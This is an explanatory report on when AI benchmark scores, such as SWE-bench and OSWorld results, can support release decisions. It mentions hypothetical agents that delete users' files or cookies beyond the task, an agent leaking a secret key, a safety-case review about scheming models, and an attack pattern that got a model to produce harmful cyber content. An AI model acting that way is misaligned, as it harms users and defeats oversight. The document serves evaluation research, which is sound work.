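# When a benchmark result is valid enough to support a release decision

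## Benchmarks, scores and release decisions

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with rules for grading each answer and combining the grades into a score. Researchers have long used benchmarks to compare methods. AI companies now also cite the scores when they decide whether to release a system, to whom, and with what safeguards. Outside evaluators and regulators cite them when they review those decisions. OpenAI writes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) that such results inform its deployment and safety decisions. Whether a score can support these decisions depends on how people produced it and what they want to conclude from it.

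### From answers to a score

Benchmark scores are usually simple to calculate. A system that passes 485 of 500 tasks scores 97%, and each task is worth 0.2 percentage points. Most of the judgement goes into choosing the tasks and setting up the grader, which is the program, model or person that decides whether a task was done. HELM, SWE-bench and OSWorld, three widely used benchmarks, choose and grade their tasks quite differently.

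Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) comes from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani, Tony Lee and colleagues published it in 2022, when developers tested their models on different datasets with different prompts and nobody could compare the results. HELM tests models on scenarios, each of which pairs a use of a language model, such as answering questions about a passage or summarising a news story, with a dataset. The first version tested 30 models on 16 core scenarios under the same conditions. For each scenario it measured up to seven things, which were accuracy, calibration (whether a model is right about as often as its confidence implies), robustness to small changes such as typing errors, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency.

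HELM produces a large grid of scores, but ranking models requires one number for each. HELM at first used the mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a given model beats on each scenario, averaged over all the scenarios. A model that beats 20 of the 29 other models on one scenario gets 20/29 there, or about 0.69. The result therefore depends on which models are included. Adding a few weak models raises every strong model's win rate, even though none of its answers have changed. HELM Capabilities, a leaderboard that the Stanford group launched in 2025, instead uses a plain average of scores over five scenarios, which cover general knowledge, graduate-level science, instruction following, conversation and mathematics. Other HELM leaderboards include HELM Safety, which covers harmful output, and MedHELM, which covers medical work. Each leaderboard ranks models separately, so HELM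 has no single top score.

SWE-bench tests one kind of work, making changes to real software. Each task starts from an issue, a bug report or feature request that someone filed on the code-hosting site GitHub and the project's developers later resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and must write a change to the code (a patch). The grader applies the patch and runs tests that the model has not seen. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. Others passed before and must still pass, which catches patches that break something else. A task counts as solved only if every test passes (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

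The original SWE-bench, from 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The SWE-bench website also lists a 300-task version that is cheaper to run (Lite), 300 tasks in nine programming languages (Multilingual) and 480 tasks whose issues have visual elements (Multimodal). Verified and Pro matter most for release announcements. OpenAI made Verified in 2024 because some of the original tasks were impossible to solve as written. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard from Vals AI, a company that runs its own tests of models, lists 455 of the 500 as taking less than an hour.

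SWE-Bench Pro came a year later and has longer tasks. Its reference solutions change an average of 107 lines of code across four files, according to the launch post from Scale AI, the company that built it (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). Of the 1,865 tasks, which come from 41 codebases, Scale published 731 and holds back 858. The remaining 276 come from the private code of 18 startups, which is unlikely to be in models' training data. Pro uses the same grading rule as SWE-bench.

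OSWorld tests whether an AI agent (a model that takes a series of actions towards a goal) can use a computer. *OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes 369 tasks on the Ubuntu operating system. Each task starts in a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one), with files in place and programs open as if someone had already begun the work. The agent reads an instruction, such as to update a bookkeeping sheet with recent transactions. It sees the screen, moves the mouse and types. It stops when it declares the task finished or impossible, or when it reaches the step limit, which was 15 in the first experiments.

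A script then checks the state of the machine. For the bookkeeping task, it compares the spreadsheet with a correct copy. For a request to clear Amazon's cookies, it reads the browser's cookie data. The research group Epoch AI notes that intermediate steps do not count, so an agent is not penalised for reaching the right end state in an unintended way. Thirty of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and the agent gets credit for recognising that they cannot be done.

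XLANG Lab, which developed OSWorld, collected about 300 reported problems with the benchmark and released a repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025. The OSWorld website lets testers leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, so some scores cover 369 tasks and others 361.

OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, is a much harder benchmark than the original OSWorld. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) describes 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes for the original. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent has to find the right amount in messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, respond to a message that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. The grader checks the final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task and reports two scores. Binary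 completion is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passed, and the partial score is the average credit over the checkpoints.

An agent's partial score can be much higher than its completion rate. The best agent in the first tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8% in the same run. Someone who plans to check the agent's work and finish it by hand might reasonably use the partial score, but the completion rate is what matters if the agent will file claims unattended.

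### The best scores in late 2026

A benchmark score measures a model together with its harness, which is the software around the model during a test, including its prompts, tools, memory and retry rules. When Vals AI tested Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified in two harnesses, the model solved 88.6% of the tasks in one and 85.8% in the other. So it matters who ran a test, and top scores come from sources that differ in who ran the test.

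For SWE-bench Pro, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* reports Scale's own runs, while R&D World (2026) and Morph reproduce figures from the models' developers, which are much higher. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* copies the official results. Steel.dev collects OSWorld 2.0 scores from everyone who publishes them, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from November 2026, gives a figure for a still newer version, OSWorld 2.1.

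| Benchmark | Best score | System | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 97.0% | Claude Opus 5 | Vals AI, own run, September 2026 |
| SWE-bench Pro, Scale's runs | 61.5% | Muse Spark 1.1 | Scale Labs |
| SWE-bench Pro, developers' figures | 89.9% | Claude Opus 5.5 | Morph, November 2026 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 90.2% | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | Yutori, August 2026 |
| OSWorld 2.0, binary completion | 41.7% | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic's run, in Steel.dev |
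| OSWorld 2.0, partial score | 77.9% | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic's run, in Steel.dev |
| OSWorld 2.1, offline set, partial score | 89.3% | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic, November 2026 |

Several of these scores call for caution. Morph took the 89.9% on SWE-bench Pro from an aggregate of vendors' numbers, and it is well above the 80.3% for Claude Mythos 5 that R&D World took from Anthropic's own documentation in June. Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading for its OSWorld 2.0 run. The next-best completion rate that Steel.dev lists is 32.0%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. On OSWorld-Verified, the leading single model in Yutori's copy is Claude Fable 5, at 86.0%. In Xie and colleagues' tests of the original OSWorld tasks, people completed 72.4% and the best agent at the time completed about 12%.

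Benchmarks now become outdated quickly. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Vals AI no longer runs SWE-bench Verified on new models because the scores have clustered near the top. OpenAI stopped recommending both Verified and Pro after finding faulty tasks in each. Anthropic's results table for Claude Fable 5.2 lists newer coding tests instead of SWE-bench. Anyone reviewing a release in late 2026 will therefore see scores on benchmarks that are only months old and have had little outside scrutiny.

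### What a release decision can be

A release decision is a choice to release, restrict, delay or withhold an AI system, or to add safeguards before releasing it. General release makes the system available to anyone who signs up. If the developer also publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

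Many releases fall somewhere between open and closed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's tests and risks, describes one model released in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. Similarly, when the later Fable 5.2's safeguards flag a question about biology or cybersecurity, a less capable model often answers instead. Security and life-science teams can apply for fuller access.

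A developer can also delay a release. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because of the model's cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI released it in September 2026 to a limited set of organisations first, and paying ChatGPT users were due to get access within days.

Benchmark scores can favor or discourage a release. A high score for fixing bugs helps a company argue that a coding product is ready to sell. A high score on a hacking test is a reason for safeguards or delay, and after a low one, the company may decide it needs neither. Many developers have written safety frameworks that tie release decisions to test results. But the benchmark has to measure what the decision depends on. R&D World reports nearly identical scores for Mythos 5 and Fable 5: 80.3% and 80.0% on SWE-bench Pro, and 85.0% for both on OSWorld-Verified. Those scores couldn't show which model Anthropic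 would offer to the public, because that decision depended on dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity, which neither benchmark is designed to measure.

### Validity and reliability

The validity of an AI benchmark score is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of it, so the same score can be valid for one decision and invalid for another. Specialists in educational testing stopped treating validity as a fixed property of a test decades ago, but people often still speak of benchmarks that way. In his 1989 chapter *Validity*, the psychologist Samuel Messick defined validity as a judgement about how far evidence and theory support the inferences people draw from test scores and the actions they base on them. The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly, takes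 the same position and advises against the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test".

Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, according to *OSWORLD 2.0*. Suppose a company wants to offer the model as a helper for short desktop chores, with the user watching and ready to step in. The benchmark's tasks are a lot like those chores, so the score is relevant evidence, though the company would still have to check the grading and the test conditions. If the company instead wants to sell the model as an agent that handles whole office procedures on its own, the tasks are a poor match. They rarely involve more than one or two programs and take a person a couple of minutes. The same model finished about one in five of the long procedures in OSWorld 2.0. The 83.5% is a correct score, but it does not support the second decision.

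Reliability is a different property. It is how consistent a score is when someone repeats the test. A perfectly reliable result can still be misleading. For example, in the OSWorld task about Amazon's cookies, the simplified script that Xie and colleagues print checks only that the cookies from Amazon are gone. An agent that deleted every cookie in the browser, and so logged the user out of every other site as well, would pass every time. The result would be reliable, but it would provide no evidence that the agent leaves alone what the user did not ask it to touch.

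Poor reliability weakens validity. If a system's score varies by ten points between identical runs, the score cannot support a decision that depends on a five-point difference, however well the tasks match the intended use.

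## Stating the claim the score must support

People often cite benchmark scores to support claims like "this model is good at coding". That claim is too vague to test. A model might fix small bugs reliably and still be poor at designing a new program, and both count as coding. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST about its draft guidance, includes defining the objective in the first stage of an evaluation, along with choosing the benchmark and before running any tests.

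### The parts of a testable claim

A testable claim specifies a system, an ability or behaviour, the conditions, a comparison or threshold, and the action that follows if the claim is true. Suppose a company with an online shop is deciding whether its engineers may use a coding agent. It could replace "good at coding" with this claim:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| System | Version 3 of the agent, with its standard prompts and tools, |
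| Ability | fixes bugs in the shop's Python code that would take an engineer less than an hour, |
| Conditions | in one attempt, for at most $2 per bug and without human help, |
| Threshold | well enough that an engineer would accept at least 70% of the patches. |
| Action | If so, engineers may use it for six months and must review every patch. |

The company could check this claim by giving the agent 200 recent bugs and having engineers judge the patches. If they would accept only 90, the claim is false and the engineers don't get the agent. The claim's wording also makes it easier to see how well a published score supports it. SWE-bench Verified also consists mostly of short Python tasks, so Claude Opus 5's 97% is relevant. But the benchmark's code is open-source, and its grader only runs tests, while the company cares about an engineer's opinion of each patch.

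Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, uses a similar list that also includes the period a claim covers. The period matters because a developer can change a model without changing the product's name. Reynolds also wants a rule for which cases count. In one example, an employment-law group in Ontario is considering a research tool that it would authorise for only two questions: whether a termination clause is enforceable, and how much notice is likely to be reasonable. The claim excludes requests that concern other jurisdictions or lack essential facts. If the group had written "legal research" instead, a good score on almost any legal benchmark would have seemed relevant.

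Even a carefully argued claim can lack some of these parts. In 2025 Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a three-month outside review of the argument. The six reviewers praised its clear structure but could not tell exactly what it covered. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers defined it themselves as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties. They did not know whether "the model" included its tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also could not establish whether DeepMind had used the argument in its decision to deploy the model.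 DeepMind did not specify what would make the argument out of date, although developers have commercial reasons to improve some of the abilities that the argument relied on the model not having.

### Capability, comparison, safeguards and inability

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) divides the claims that evaluators usually test into three kinds:

- Capability under strong elicitation: a system can do a certain type of task when testers draw out its strongest credible performance.
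- Controlled comparison: one system outperforms another on the same tasks, with the same grading and budget.
- Safeguard robustness: a system's protections hold against the strongest credible attack from a particular kind of adversary.

Each kind of claim needs its own choice of harness, so a test designed for one may not support another. OpenAI does not address claims about misalignment, such as whether a model tends to deceive its users, because researchers still know too little about how the harness affects those tests.

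Release decisions also often depend on an inability claim, the claim that a system cannot do something dangerous. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) defines this to mean that the system lacks the ability "even absent any safeguards". If a model could carry out a cyberattack but refuses to, an inability claim is false, and its developer needs a claim about safeguards instead.

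Goemans and colleagues show how to make an inability claim testable. They start from the claim that a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, which nobody can measure directly. They then pick a specific danger, that the system might help a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could. To test for it, they use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. Their final claim is that the system did not score above the apprentice baseline on a set of these exercises.

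Failing the tasks is evidence of safety only if a system that fails them would also fail at the real attack. If the tasks are harder than the attack, a model could fail all of them and still be dangerous. In *Safety Cases* (2024), a red team, a group that plays the attacker, therefore first works out how someone could cause harm and then designs tasks that anyone following those strategies would have to be able to do. The argument still assumes that extra training on the tasks reliably brings out any hidden ability, that the system will not gain the ability after release, and that the red team is about as good as real users at thinking of ways to cause harm.

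### Which error matters most

A score can be too high or too low, and which error is worse depends on the claim. If the shop's test overstates the agent's ability, the company pays for patches that its engineers reject. If the test understates it, the company misses out on a useful tool, which is usually a smaller loss. But when the claim is that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a score that is too low can lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

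| Claim | Example | Error it can least afford |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, for a buyer | The agent fixes 70% of the shop's bugs | A score that is too high |
| Comparison | Agent A fixes more bugs than agent B | An error that favours one agent |
| Safeguard robustness | Expert attackers cannot get hacking help from the model | Too few successful attacks in the test |
| Inability | Without safeguards, the model cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level | A score that is too low |

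Some errors that would invalidate the other claims don't affect a comparison. If a faulty grader adds five points to both agents' scores, the better agent still scores higher. If it adds five points to only one agent's score, the company may choose the wrong agent.

The results of safeguard tests depend heavily on the attacker's skill. OpenAI cites a test of its model GPT-5.5 in which experts from the UK's AI Security Institute found a single attack pattern that got the model to produce harmful cyber content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. Simpler prompting could have missed this weakness and made the safeguards look stronger than they were.

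Inability claims are especially hard to support because they need an upper limit on what a model can do, and a test score gives only a lower limit. If a model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks without cheating, a tester with better tools or a larger budget might get it to 40%. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the worst behaviour testers find is likewise only a lower bound on the worst possible, so risk evaluations tend to underestimate the danger. It concludes that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

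A low score is weak evidence of inability unless the testers can show that they tried hard to get a high one. Their expectations can keep them from trying hard enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) includes a checklist of ways an inability argument can fail. One is that the test's designers assumed from the start that AI systems lacked the ability. The checklist also recommends lowering confidence in a test when similar methods have missed abilities elsewhere.

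Developers also can't keep making inability claims as their models improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would rely on these claims at first, then need other arguments once their systems crossed dangerous capability thresholds. Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 with safeguards is an example of the later situation. The public release depends on whether the safeguards work, and a low score on a hacking benchmark is no longer the main evidence.

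### From observed performance to a decision

Several steps separate test data from a release decision, even when the claim is clear. Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, proposed treating these steps as an argument whose plausibility others can check (*An Argument-based Approach to Validation*). *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to Kane's framework, names four inferences. For the shop's coding agent they would be:

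1. Scoring goes from the agent's patches to a number, such as 150 acceptable patches out of 200. The engineers must have judged the patches correctly.
2. Generalisation goes from those 200 bugs to all bugs of the same kind under the same conditions. The sample must be fair and large enough.
3. Extrapolation goes from the test to everyday work, where bug reports may be vague and other people are changing the same code.
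4. Implications go from expected performance at work to the decision. The company must be right that the useful 75% of patches are worth the time spent reviewing the other 25%.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adapts this approach to machine-learning benchmarks. Following Kane, it compares the inferences to the spans of a bridge, because the failure of one can be enough to undermine the conclusion. For example, perfect grading would not help the shop if its everyday bugs were nothing like the ones in the test.

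When a score supports a claim only weakly, they recommend narrowing the claim. Their example is ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs long used to measure progress in image recognition. When Recht and colleagues built a new test set by the original method, models' accuracy was about 11 to 14 percentage points lower, but their ranking stayed largely the same. ImageNet scores were therefore a poor guide to a model's accuracy on other photographs but a much better guide to which of two models was more accurate, so someone choosing between models could still use them.

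Every study in an argument can be sound and still leave untested something the conclusion depends on. Reynolds describes a model that answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it gets the relevant texts, and lawyers who catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a legal research tool. These results do not show that the reviewed memos are reliable, because neither study measured how often the tool misses important cases. If the tool fails to find an important case for 20% of requests, and the lawyers do not run their own search, one memo in five is still seriously flawed even though both percentages are correct.

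Averages can be misleading even when two studies cover the same drafts. In another of Reynolds's examples, reviewers catch 90% of the defects across all systems. The systems with the best benchmark scores mostly leave out relevant cases, which reviewers find hard to spot, while the weaker ones mostly invent citations, which reviewers catch easily. The 90% therefore overstates how much review helps with the best-scoring systems, which are the ones a firm would probably buy. The firm could avoid both problems by checking a sample of its own reviewed memos against an independently prepared list of cases, and it would not need the benchmark for that decision.

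### The distance between the test and the claim

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel, Wang and Koyejo, 2025) gives policymakers a quicker check. A reader should establish what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. The further the claim goes beyond the test, the more evidence it needs. It also matters a lot whether the claim is about a criterion, which people can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, or a construct, which they can't, such as intelligence.

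Their main example is GPQA, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Suppose a model gets a high score. The claim that it would do about as well on new questions of the same kind mostly requires the existing questions to be a fair sample. The claim that it would pass a university's doctoral exams goes further. Someone would have to show that GPQA scores predict results on such exams, or give the model the exams.

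Stanford HAI quotes Anthropic's claim that the model has "graduate-level reasoning". This claim is about a construct, so a GPQA score alone doesn't support it. The claim also needs evidence that the questions measure reasoning and not just memory, and that models with high scores do well on other tests of reasoning.

The person making a release decision can often avoid constructs. For example, the shop needs to know how many of the agent's patches its engineers would accept, and it can find that out without settling whether the agent "understands" software.

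### When evidence determines the action

A claim can match the test closely and still not settle whether to release. Two agents might pass exactly the same 80% of a set of desktop tasks, but one leaves the user's other files alone while the other deletes files it does not need. The grader doesn't detect the deletions because it checks only the file named in the task. A company should release only the first agent, but their results are identical, so no rule based only on those results can separate them.

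Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, turn this problem into a mathematical condition. Let E(s) be the evidence that a benchmark records about a system s, and let D(s) be the right action for that system. The benchmark is complete for the decision if there is a rule φ that gives the right action for every system from the evidence alone:

D(s) = φ(E(s)) for every s, or D = φ∘E.

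Such a rule exists only if all systems with the same evidence require the same action. Mansouri and Arai call a group of systems with the same evidence a fiber, and call the fiber mixed if its members require different actions. The two agents form a mixed fiber. Since E is the same for both, φ must give the same answer for both, and that answer will be wrong for one of them.

The company needs new evidence, because any average, ranking or confidence interval it calculates from E will be the same for both agents. For example, it could put unrelated files on the test machine and check afterwards whether they are still there. Saved logs might also be enough, if they record what each agent deleted.

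Mansouri and Arai applied their condition to existing scientific datasets, none of which are about language models. One of them, Tox21, contains results from laboratory toxicity tests, or assays, on chemical compounds. They treated seven assays as the benchmark and an eighth, SR-p53, as the result the decision depended on. They report that 97.9% of the groups of compounds with identical results on the seven assays were mixed.

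They then compared two decision methods on held-out compounds. The first gave each compound the most common SR-p53 result in its group and was wrong for 1.19% of them. The stricter method relied on the seven assays only if at least 50 known compounds had the same seven results and all had the same SR-p53 result. Otherwise, it used the compound's actual SR-p53 result. This reduced false decisions to 0.027%.

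### Whether a release decision can meet the condition

Tox21 errors fell because the stricter method decided only 0.66% of compounds from the seven assays and used the actual SR-p53 result for all the others, which makes the improvement less impressive. Mansouri and Arai calculate that the method is worthwhile only if running the SR-p53 assay costs less than 1.18% of what a wrong decision costs, or less than $118 if a mistake costs $10,000. In the JARVIS materials dataset, where decisions from the benchmark were wrong 20.3% of the time, further measurement was worth up to 20.7% of the cost of a mistake.

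The condition is also very strict. A single exception makes a group of any size mixed, so 97.9% of groups can be mixed while few decisions are wrong. The seven assays still weren't very informative, since using them produced about 85% as many errors as giving every compound the same answer.

Mansouri and Arai also give a looser condition for cases in which some mistakes are cheap. It requires one action that is nearly as good as the best action for every system in the group. More precisely, if L(a, s) is the loss from taking action a with system s, there must be an action whose loss is never more than ε above the lowest possible loss for that system. Here are some invented losses for the two agents:

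| Action | Loss with the careful agent | Loss with the agent that deletes files | Largest avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Withhold | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Release with automatic backups | 1 | 3 | 3 |

If the company can accept an avoidable loss of 5, it can release either agent with backups without finding out which one it has. A safeguard can therefore reduce the evidence needed for a decision. But backups help only because users can get their files back, and a developer about to publish a model's weights has no similar option.

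A developer can hardly check groups of language models the way Mansouri and Arai checked compounds. Even if 50 compounds all agree, that only rules out a disagreement rate above 5.8%, at 95% confidence, and a developer is unlikely to have 50 models with identical scores and known behaviour in real use. The condition is more practical as a way to look for missing evidence. Before relying on a score, a reviewer can try to describe two systems that would get the same results but should lead to different decisions. If the reviewer can think of a realistic pair, the developer should next measure what distinguishes them.

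## Checking that the tasks represent the intended use

Once the claim is clear, a reviewer can compare it with what the benchmark actually contains. Suppose a company wants an agent to handle its staff's travel, from booking trips to filing expense claims, and the agent's developer cites a high score on OSWorld. The reviewer could check the fit in five steps:

1. Define the construct. Handling travel might mean getting bookings and claims through the company's systems correctly, without help and without disturbing anything else.
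2. List what the real work demands. The people who do it now could supply most of the list, such as reading receipts, following the travel policy, coping with a cancelled flight and asking about a missing invoice.
3. Compare the list with the tasks. This means reading the tasks themselves, because a benchmark's description rarely mentions what it lacks.
4. Look for other skills that affect the score, such as guessing what a vague instruction means.
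5. Look for evidence that the score predicts an outcome outside the test, such as the share of claims that the accounts department accepts.

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to represent. External validity is how well a result from test conditions holds in real use, and the last step checks it most directly.

Comparing the list with the tasks can reveal large gaps. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the model capabilities relevant to the EU AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned reliable performance. No question covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. A regulator worried about losing control of a model could not use high scores on those questions to judge whether it has these abilities.

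Statistics can help show whether a score reflects skills the benchmark was not meant to measure. If a benchmark measures reasoning, its scores should correlate with those of other reasoning tests (convergent validity) and less strongly with those of tests of something else (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this idea to the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. It also notes that few benchmarks have evidence of construct validity, so a new one may agree with an old one that is itself invalid.

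### A review of 445 benchmark papers

Benchmark designers often skip some of these steps. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, then narrowed the pool by searching titles and abstracts and screening the results with an AI model. Twenty-nine specialists made the final selection and answered 21 questions about each paper, such as how it defined the ability being tested and where its tasks came from.

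About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned contested ideas, such as harmlessness. That means only about 41% of all the papers defined something on which people largely agree. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Just over half (53.4%) gave any evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models, so readers of the rest could not tell from the analysis whether one model's lead was due to chance.

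Many designers also reused old material. The results section gives 42.6% for data from earlier benchmarks and 38.2% for human exams and other existing sources, while the recommendations give 38.2% for earlier benchmarks and exams together. Reuse can make scores misleading. For example, AIME is a mathematics exam that bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on them would be a poor guide to how well it handles more difficult numbers.

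The review's exact percentages are less certain than its overall findings. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (a mean kappa of 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also has no papers from after 2024, so it doesn't cover SWE-Bench Pro or OSWorld 2.0. Still, it gives good reason not to assume that a benchmark from a leading conference has passed these checks.

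### What OSWorld tasks test

Epoch AI made this comparison for OSWorld by reading the tasks. One reviewer classified the 361 tasks that don't need Google Drive, leaving out the eight that do. Another checked a random sample, and most of the reported percentages account for how often the two agreed. They found the tasks realistic but simple, such as adding page numbers to a document. The median task takes six actions, and only 12% take more than 20. One of the longest, marking multiple-choice exams and entering the scores in a spreadsheet, takes 104 actions.

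All the tasks run on Ubuntu, mostly with open-source programs, while most offices use Windows and Microsoft Office. Epoch doesn't consider this a serious problem, because training on one operating system seems to help with others and large developers probably train on all of them.

A bigger concern is that OSWorld tests the use of a graphical interface (finding and clicking the right things on a screen) less than people might expect. An agent can complete about 15% of the tasks with only a terminal, a window for typed commands. In one, the user wants to force a frozen word processor to quit from the command line. In a further 30% or so, typed commands and short Python programs can replace much of the clicking. For example, a person who wanted to fill each blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it would do so in the spreadsheet, but an agent can get the same credit by writing a few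 lines of code. Epoch saw Claude Sonnet 4 install spreadsheet-editing packages even when its harness had no tool for running code.

Nearly half of OSWorld is weak evidence that an agent can operate a booking system through buttons and menus. This matters if the travel company's agent can reach the booking system only that way, but not if the company only needs correct spreadsheets.

The score also depends on how well an agent guesses what instructions mean. In one task, the agent must align "the first textbox" to the right on slide 3, to the center on slide 4 and to the left on slide 5. This could mean moving the text inside the box or moving the box itself. On two of the slides, the box belongs to a group, so the instruction could refer to the whole group or just the top box. One of Epoch's reviewers considered the task fatally ambiguous. The other guessed correctly that the agent should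 align the text inside the top box.

Office workers also give vague instructions, so some ambiguity is realistic, but a human assistant could ask what they meant. Epoch reasons that ambiguity affects at most 28% of the tasks, since people completed 72% of them in the original tests. But people may have guessed correctly on many ambiguous tasks, so the share could be higher.

About 10% of the tasks have serious errors, which Epoch says is typical for an AI benchmark. In one, the reference answer to a calculation is wrong. In another, the user asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, and the grader fails any agent that doesn't also set both times to noon. Some graders are too lenient. When the user wants to zoom out "a little bit" from 260%, an agent passes even if it shrinks the spreadsheet to an impractical 10%.

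These errors matter more now than when Epoch wrote its review, because the best agents' scores have risen from almost 70% to about 90%. Unless XLANG Lab has since repaired most of the faulty tasks, they could make up much of what the leading agents still fail.

OSWorld also changes over time. About 10% of the tasks depend on live websites. The grader for a hotel search on TripAdvisor looks for elements at exact places in the page's code, so redesigning the site could make the task impossible. XLANG Lab's July 2025 update changed most of the instructions and graders, and the lab had changed another 10% or so of the instructions by the time of the review. Repairing a task can also make it easier, so an agent that scores higher than last year's may be no better. Anyone comparing two agents needs results from the same version, preferably from runs close together in time.

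### What OSWorld 2.0 changes and leaves out

OSWorld 2.0 is much closer to whole office procedures:

| | OSWorld | OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 369, or 361 without Google Drive | 108 |
| Median time for a person | About 2 minutes | About 1.6 hours |
| Average programs or services per task | 1.35 | 2.44 |
| Average steps by an agent | About 30 | More than 250 |
| Websites | Live sites in about 10% of tasks | 31 sites that the benchmark hosts itself |

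The self-hosted websites, which include email, banking and team chat, stay the same from one run to the next, but some tasks change while the agent is working. In a purchasing task, new chat messages alter the budget and supplier rules. Other tasks include a simulated user who can answer the agent's questions. Two people worked through every task from start to finish to check that it was possible and that the grading made sense.

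The total score still doesn't show how results vary with task length. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that in June 2026 tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of those that take more than 163 minutes. If the company's expense claims usually take half an hour, the results for short tasks are more relevant than the total. But the time a task takes a person is only a rough guide to how hard it is for an agent. Only 11.1% of the tasks that take a person less than 30 minutes were easy for agents. For example, an agent that sees only occasional screenshots may be unable to close a moving pop-up that a person closes without thinking.

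Only six tasks test whether an agent asks the user for missing information, and only ten change while the agent is working. An agent that never asks questions could fail all six and still complete 94% of the benchmark. That would be a serious weakness for the travel company, which may have to deal with missing receipts every day.

Another limitation is that trained annotators made about 90% of the tasks after learning each field from tutorials, documentation and their own experiments with the software. Interviews with practitioners produced good ideas but were expensive, so they supplied only a small share. The benchmark's developers also acknowledge that some occupations are underrepresented because their work is hard to recreate and grade.

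Hosting the websites makes the test repeatable but removes some obstacles that agents face on real sites, such as anti-bot checks. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) treats both such obstacles and qualities of the output other than correctness as threats to external validity.

OSWorld 2.0 also doesn't fully separate using a graphical interface from programming, although the interface is central to its design. GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, files and direct connections to software, compared with about 37% for Claude Opus 4.7. OSWorld 2.0 separately checks a subset of tasks for side effects. In one example, an agent successfully uploads a software project but exposes a secret key in one of the files. A reviewer who looks only at the completion rate could miss this.

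### What happens when users choose the tasks

Researchers can also get tasks from users. In *Computer Agent Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people to type in their own computer tasks. Two anonymous agents attempted each task on identical machines, and the user voted for the better agent. The researchers used 2,201 votes from 1,058 users to calculate Elo ratings for 12 agents, where a higher rating means a better chance of winning a comparison.

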